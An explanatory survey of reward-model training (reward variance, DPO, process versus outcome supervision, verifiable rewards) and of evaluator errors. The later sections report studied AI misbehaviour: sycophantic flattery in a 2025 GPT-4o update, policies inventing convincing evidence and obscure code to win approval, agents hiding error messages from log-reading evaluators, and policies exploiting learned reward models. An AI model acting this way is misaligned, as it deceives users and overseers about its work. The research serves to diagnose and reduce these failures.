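Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on verdicts held out from training. This test can miss a rare kind of failure, such as the robot opening the wrong drawer, because rare failures barely change the average. It also measures only the order of the scores, not the distance between them.

Suppose a policy writes draft A half the time and draft B half the time, and A is better. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both models are perfectly accurate on this pair because they rank A above B. But in basic reinforcement learning, the size of the update towards A is proportional to the difference between the scores, so the policy initially learns a hundred times more slowly from the second model. Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would fix this example, but rescaling would not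 help much if most of a model's score range were taken up by outputs the policy almost never writes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores spread over the outputs a policy is likely to produce. In the example, the variance is 0.25 for the first model and 0.000025 for the second. They prove that low variance makes training slow no matter how accurate the model is. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold.

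They then put several rewards on the same overall scale and used them to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. A separate, high-quality reward model supplied the true reward. The learned models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
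| Learned, half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| The true reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward with scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version ranks every pair correctly, yet the policy's true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned model even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other outputs. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from a handful of rewards, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate but slow to train the policy.

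Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Reward models that were accurate only on outputs from other sources were particularly poor for training and tended to cause overoptimization. Best-of-n selection, however, depends only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for it.

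They also tested four public reward models that scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark. No reward model produced the best results for every policy. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance, and policies trained on it made the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but they did not achieve the highest true reward. So developers can't tell from leaderboard rank which model to train with. The useful test is a short training run with the policy in question, with the results checked independently of the reward model.

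### Training on comparisons without a reward model

If the reward model is where the trouble starts, one might try to do without it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular way of doing this, usually called DPO. It takes the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

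$Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right)$$

The program can now adjust the policy until this formula predicts the verdicts, using the same loss that would otherwise train a reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this removes the separate reward model and reinforcement learning, which makes training simpler and more stable.

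Direct preference optimization still relies on a proxy reward, which is implied by the policy's own probabilities and rests on the same limited set of verdicts. With $\beta = 0.1$, predicting a 73% preference for A over B requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to rise to about 22,000 times its starting value. If evaluators always prefer the same output in a pair, the loss sets no limit on this ratio, so the policy can keep drifting from where it started.

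The original DPO paper left open whether the method overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does. As policies moved away from their starting points, the share of their answers that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but a curve of the best-of-n shape fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimization.

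### What developers use in 2026

The leading laboratories disclose little about how they combine these methods today, but public accounts describe a different role for each. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) separates imitation of demonstrations, which teaches a model the form of an answer, from preference tuning by RLHF or DPO, which teaches taste through a learned judge. In a third method, reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, a program scores the output, for example by running a unit test on code or comparing an answer with the correct one.

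Verifiable rewards have drawn much recent attention, especially since the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train its reasoning model R1. Verma worked with one or a few graphics processors, so the book is a guide to published methods, not evidence of what large laboratories do internally. The limit on verifiable rewards is the same for everyone, however, because a program can check the final number in a calculation but not whether a summary is any good.

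## Mathematics problems: judging the final answer or judging each step

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so verdicts on these answers take little effort to produce and are nearly always correct. A reward model that learns from them therefore has little evaluator error to copy. However, the verdicts don't show whether each step was sound, since a solution with a faulty step can still reach the correct answer. Training on the final result alone is called *outcome supervision*, and training on verdicts about the steps is called *process supervision*.

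### Picking one solution out of a hundred

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They trained a language model on written solutions and had it write 100 new solutions to each training problem. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and they trained a second model, the *verifier*, to predict the label. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score (best-of-n selection).

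The verifier is a reward model trained on approve-or-reject verdicts, which the answer key determines. After every word or part of a word, it predicts the label of the whole solution. A verifier trained this way eventually beat one that made a prediction only after the complete text. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the extra predictions push the model to judge the reasoning throughout rather than memorize answers.

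With the full set of training problems, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. Searching more candidate solutions improved the results up to 400 per problem. Beyond that, the results got worse, a form of overoptimization that probably occurs because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

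### Two errors that cancel

A straight path is 30 metres long. A gardener plants a tree every 5 metres, including one at each end, and one tree dies. The path has six gaps, so the gardener planted seven trees, and six are still alive.

Suppose Ben counts the gaps instead of the trees and then forgets to subtract the dead tree, so his errors cancel. Carla counts the trees correctly but makes a mistake in the subtraction.

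| Line of the solution | Label from the final answer | Label from judging the step |
|---|---|---|
| Ben: "30 ÷ 5 = 6, so there are 6 trees." | Correct | Wrong |
| Ben: "So 6 trees are alive." | Correct | Wrong |
| Carla: "There are 6 gaps, so there are 7 trees." | Incorrect | Right |
| Carla: "7 − 1 = 5, so 5 trees are alive." | Incorrect | Wrong |

Outcome supervision on these two solutions trains the verifier to give Ben's miscount a high score and Carla's correct count a low one. If two trees had died, Ben's method would still give six, but the right answer would be five.

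Over many solutions the damage can average out. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions start with seven trees, and 54 of those reach the right answer. The other 40 start with six trees, and only 4 of those reach the right answer, because they also forget the dead tree. The verifier's best estimate of the chance of a right answer is then 90% after "7 trees" and 10% after "6 trees". It has learned that Ben's first line is bad from labels on final answers alone.

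A correct final answer is good evidence of correct reasoning only if errors rarely cancel out, and some problems make this more likely to happen. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes pupils who work out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and "it's negative so -3". Their answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. In that study's data, two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases in which a misconception led to a right answer.

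### Answer labels that produced a judge of steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one reward model on final answers, with 96 solutions to each training problem. They trained the other on 9,856 labels for individual steps, which came from people marking the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Because the step data was so limited, they started the step-trained model from the answer-trained one, so the two were not fully independent.

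The answer-trained model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Carla's first line, for example, is sound, but her final answer is wrong because she later slips in the subtraction. A model that recognizes sound steps will rate the line as correct, since it can't predict the slip, and so will match the step label but not the final-answer label.

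The study measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a correct answer contained a wrong step. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose which one to return.

| Training of the policy | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
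| Rewarded for correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewarded by the answer-trained model | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The last column is based on 200 solutions per system, and the raters often disagreed, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% means little. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that a policy learned sounder reasoning from a model's prediction of the answer label than from the label itself, presumably because the prediction depended on the steps.

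Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from this. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other tasks bad behaviour may improve the result, for example when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### 800,000 labelled steps

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for process supervision, using models based on GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The reward model learned to predict these labels, and a solution's score was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. Three steps at 90% give a score of 0.73, and if one drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08.

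The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 candidate solutions per problem. It beat the answer-trained model at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as candidates were added. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the step-trained model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. On the easiest MATH problems, the answer-trained model got slightly worse with more candidates, as Cobbe and colleagues had seen, but the step-trained model did not.

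That comparison didn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models had learned from different solutions. To save labelling effort, the researchers had mostly shown people wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model, instead of people, labelled the same solutions in different ways. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. A single verdict that rejected a solution if any step was wrong came second, and checking only the final answer came last. So step labels helped partly because they no longer rewarded solutions like Ben's, and partly because they showed where the mistake was.

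Knowing where the mistake is matters more when problems are hard. If a solution has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, only about 11% of solutions are right throughout. The label "incorrect" then adds little information because most solutions are wrong, and the reward model still has to infer which step was wrong.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2022 result mainly to the number of labels. Their curves suggest that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues had compared. They also used a stronger model and harder problems, but the smaller experiment suggests that a very large model isn't necessary to get their result. The two findings are compatible, because a reward model can learn a good deal about steps in easy arithmetic from final answers,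 and can learn more about harder problems from many step labels.

Neither study shows that step labels remain better than final-answer labels when a policy trains extensively against a reward model learned from them. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues did a little, and their policies gave wrong answers at almost the same rate, 12.7% with the reward model trained on final answers and 12.9% with the one trained on steps.

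### When a right answer is evidence of good reasoning

How much a correct answer reveals about the reasoning depends on how easily bad reasoning could have produced it. Suppose a share $p$ of solutions reason soundly and always reach the right answer, and the others reach it by luck with probability $q$. Then

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{right answer}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

| Possible answers | Chance of a lucky hit ($q$) | If half of solutions are sound | If a tenth are sound |
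|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 80% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 18% |

If the question about the path had been whether more than four trees are alive, Ben and Carla would both have been right, and the label would not have shown whether either had counted correctly. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports this problem in a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, so the model could learn to pick correct answers without mastering clinical reasoning.

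An invalid method can reach the right final answer even when many answers are possible, because mistakes aren't random guesses. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem that asks for the sum of two numbers. An invalid method finds the wrong pair but still gets the right sum, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29.

Even recent models make mistakes on the way to right answers. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. The researchers counted any false claim, whether or not the answer depended on it, so some of those 24 arguments may still hold.

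They also asked eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to look for errors in the reasoning. Given the correct answer, these judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions whose final answer was wrong, but no more, and possibly fewer, of those whose final answer was right. When the researchers told the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct, seven of them flagged errors 66 points less often than when they had the true answer. A judge told to check each step may therefore still be checking mostly the final answer.

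### Training directly on the answer

With verifiable rewards, the program that checks the answer rewards the policy directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with a model called R1-Zero. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward $r_i$ counted only relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 are correct, and correct solutions get 1 point and the others 0, each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the whole text of a correct solution more probable, so Ben's miscount would gain along with his answer. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the group teaches nothing. (The real reward also included a component for using the required format.)

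During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems, whether trained on answers or on steps, because policies had exploited them in long training runs. It did use them to train the final R1 model for helpfulness and safety, but added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since longer training on them could lead to the same exploitation.

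Lambert now describes reward models trained on final answers as a niche, but models trained on individual steps have not simply replaced them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that judging steps with a learned model brings back the weakness that checkable answers had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit such models without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) says that existing models trained on steps usually fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

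Training on final answers doesn't necessarily make the reasoning worse. *Step-KTO* (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that made at least one wrong step in 27.3% of the MATH solutions where its final answer was correct. That share fell to 21.1% after training on answers alone and to 19.9% after training that also used feedback on steps. Another language model identified the errors, so the small difference between the methods is weak evidence that feedback on steps improves reasoning.

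Checkers also make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong program. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the policy can learn to produce it, whereas random errors give the policy nothing stable to learn. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that what counts as a mistake depends on how the true reward is defined. If the true reward requires valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

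### Proofs, and a verifier that another model checks

A proof often has no final number to compare with a key. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a proof, writes an analysis of its faults and gives it a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Such a verifier is a *generative reward model*, because it writes a rationale before its verdict. Experts had scored a set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was highest when its score matched the expert's score $s$:

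$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This is outcome supervision of the verifier, and it has the same weakness. If an expert scored a proof 0.5, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the same score, even if the fault it described did not exist.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the analyses themselves and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score justified by an invented fault could earn nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. However, the quality figures came from the meta-verifier, so they partly measure how well the verifier had learned to get high ratings from it.

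The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model that wrote proofs and graded its own work. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof, gave it 0 and correctly explained the fault would earn 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect would earn nothing. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models replaced human labelling of new proofs.

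For the hardest competition problems, the system wrote many proofs and revised them until one passed 64 separate checks or the system reached a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts who marked the best proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. These marks are better evidence than the quality figures because they didn't come from the models that had supplied the rewards.

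### Credit for work not done

A program can also sometimes check the results of agents that carry out tasks for customers. In the τ-bench test, an agent handles requests to shops and airlines, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. In a live system, such a check could mean actually issuing a refund, so developers often ask a language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded.

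*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such judges can mistake failed attempts for successful ones. An agent may identify the customer, explain its plan and end with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. With general instructions, a small 7-billion-parameter judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. The share fell to 11.5% after a program repeatedly revised the judge's instructions using attempts whose true outcomes were known.

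The whole difference came from three attempts, and the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more than overall agreement, because a false pass can put a broken agent into service, while wrongly failing a successful attempt usually means only that the agent has to try again. If the judge's verdicts were also used as rewards, each false pass would make the agent more likely to write the polished confirmation the next time a booking failed.

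## Evaluators who approve the wrong things: the GPT-4o update and related experiments

In mathematics, an answer key can correct an evaluator's mistakes, but most conversations with a chat assistant have no answer key, so the reward model learns its evaluators' mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users and praised them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with people or flattering them when the facts or good judgment don't justify it.

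### The update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data.

The tests before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not added a test for it to the release process. It weighed the testers' impressions against the users' reactions and released the update.

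OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

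In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback. It was more careful about causes three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI knew that it had added the new thumbs signal, what its tests had shown and how the model behaved, but it only believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' feedback had probably made this worse. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone, so how much it contributed is unknown.

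A hypothetical example shows how the suspected mechanism could work. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI did not give the real weights.

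The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery during training, they will also reward it in the test.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, giving hands-on testing more weight, and announcing small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it said it would revise how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

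### A small preference for agreement

Eighteen months before the update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in human preference judgments. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of these judgments and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic model that predicted the human judgment from those features. Other things being equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and evaluators also favored truthful answers.

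Training can magnify a six-point preference for agreement. If evaluators choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.24 higher than the other answer. Suppose a policy agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time before training, and only agreement affects the score. With the KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries ($\beta = 0.05$), the optimal policy would agree 98% of the time. Real training stops well before reaching that optimum, and a reward for truthfulness counteracts the preference for agreeing with false claims.

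Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes agreement with false claims more common. Light training increases agreement if the agreeing answers the policy already writes score higher on average than its corrections. Under heavier training, rare high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. The agreeing answers average only 0.3, so light training makes them rarer. Heavier training with $\beta = 1$ weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. This weight averages 2.9 for agreeing answers and 2.7 for corrections, so agreement becomes more common.

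Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. A developer would still need a reliable way to recognize unwarranted agreement, and the penalty does not reduce the sycophancy the model already had.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and tested whether evaluators preferred flattering answers that endorsed them or answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the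 misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

The effect on trained policies was mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were present before it began. Best-of-n selection with the same reward model reduced other kinds.

Not all evaluators favour agreement, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

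| Collection | Who judged | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited people in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, though a reward model could still learn from these cases that agreement is good in general. The 23.4-point gap comes from the collection in which people judged answers to their own questions on an open website, which is the most similar of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

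### Advice from models and from people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selecting only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

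The Decoder describes one of them. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular reply on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that it wasn't wrong, praised the intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

In three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 people in total, participants rated flattering answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and trusted the flattering model more. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person in a conflict, 75% apologized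 or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. All participants were in the United States, and the study had no neutral model for comparison because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

The high ratings for flattery are evaluator errors only if the true reward measures how sound the advice is rather than how pleased users feel after reading it.

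### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose tasks with known answers so they could count the evaluators' mistakes. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on human judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward to imitate people, who typically check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

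Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each passage. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
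| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models' outputs barely more correct. When answering questions about passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On programming problems, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried.

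The results for passages have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training program had cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their average length. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

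Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time restoring the passages and using a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems.

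Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that truncation is common in practice and that they withheld the passage to imitate evaluators too busy to read it. The experiment is defensible, but it differs from the standard training their paper describes. It shows that a policy trained on a reward based on incomplete information can fool real people who are trying hard. It remains unclear how often ordinary training produces such a policy.

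### An evaluator who sees only the log

A reward model that isn't shown the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator who can't see what matters, like the people who judged a robot's grasp from a misleading camera angle. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that evaluators use what they can see to form a belief about what happened, and then compare outputs by the reward they expect under that belief.

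One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can let error messages appear or suppress them. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there's a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent never tried, and so values that log at −1.5.

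| What the agent does | True average | Average as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.25 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on this evaluator's comparisons teaches the agent to hide errors. The agent would stop hiding them only if the evaluator suspected a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time.

But distrust also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, so a distrustful evaluator assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to prove it did the work by printing long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, if the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't the best one, it must make the evaluator overrate its work more than the best policy would, give up some true reward so that the evaluator underrates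 it less, or do both.

If developers know what evaluators believe when they see each log, they can correct for those beliefs. In simulations, this correction produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, although the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to specify, and even if developers knew them perfectly, several different rewards could still fit every judgment.

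### Why more verdicts of the same kind don't help

Suppose 70% of evaluators approve a polished wrong answer and 60% approve a plain correct one. A reward model that predicts both shares perfectly scores the wrong answer 0.44 points higher, and a policy trained on these scores will write more answers like the wrong one.

A small sample might hide this by luck. With 20 verdicts on each answer, the correct one has about a 20% chance of getting more approvals, but with 1,000 verdicts on each, that chance is practically zero.

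Collecting more verdicts helps when each evaluator is usually right and their mistakes are unrelated. If each evaluator picks the better answer 60% of the time, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time, but if each picks it only 40% of the time, the majority picks it 32% of the time. To fix the second case, developers have to change what the evaluators know or how they judge.

### Time, expertise, critiques and hindsight

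More time should help evaluators when the evidence is in front of them, though it can't reveal an error message that isn't in the log. In the passage task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators used up their full three minutes. The programming results are less encouraging. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more mistakes. These averages are close to the ten-minute limit, and the study didn't try other limits, so an hour might have been enough.

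The GPT-4o update offers some support for using expert evaluators, because a few experienced testers noticed something that the A/B test missed. The crowdworkers who struggled with hard misconceptions were also not experts. But OpenAI's testers had only a vague impression, and OpenAI relied on the metrics instead. The students who approved 47.9% of the wrong programs were experienced programmers, and Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less skilled evaluators. Experts are also expensive, so they can judge far fewer outputs on the same budget.

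Another language model could write a critique for the evaluator to check. If the model flagged a quotation as missing from the passage, the evaluator could confirm this with a quick search instead of weighing the whole argument. The model could also read logs that the evaluator never sees. There is little direct evidence on how well critiques work against misleading outputs. Wen and colleagues credit a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues with testing critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but say that most research on helping evaluators has not tested such errors.

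A critic may also have biases of its own, or invent faults, as the proof verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 could. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the verdicts of an AI judge whose grading criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. The small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. They had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement; among randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it. Instructions can also help. Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthfulness before the conversation.

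Delayed verdicts have the strongest experimental support. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping assistants on verdicts from a language model that played the customer. The model judged one assistant at the end of the conversation, and the other after a simulation had shown it whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The second assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product too favourably, so it has less to gain from false claims.

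Two hundred people then used the assistants to choose products with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Their utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought an unsuitable product, and up to 1, depending on price, if they bought a suitable one.

| | Immediate verdicts | Verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
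| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

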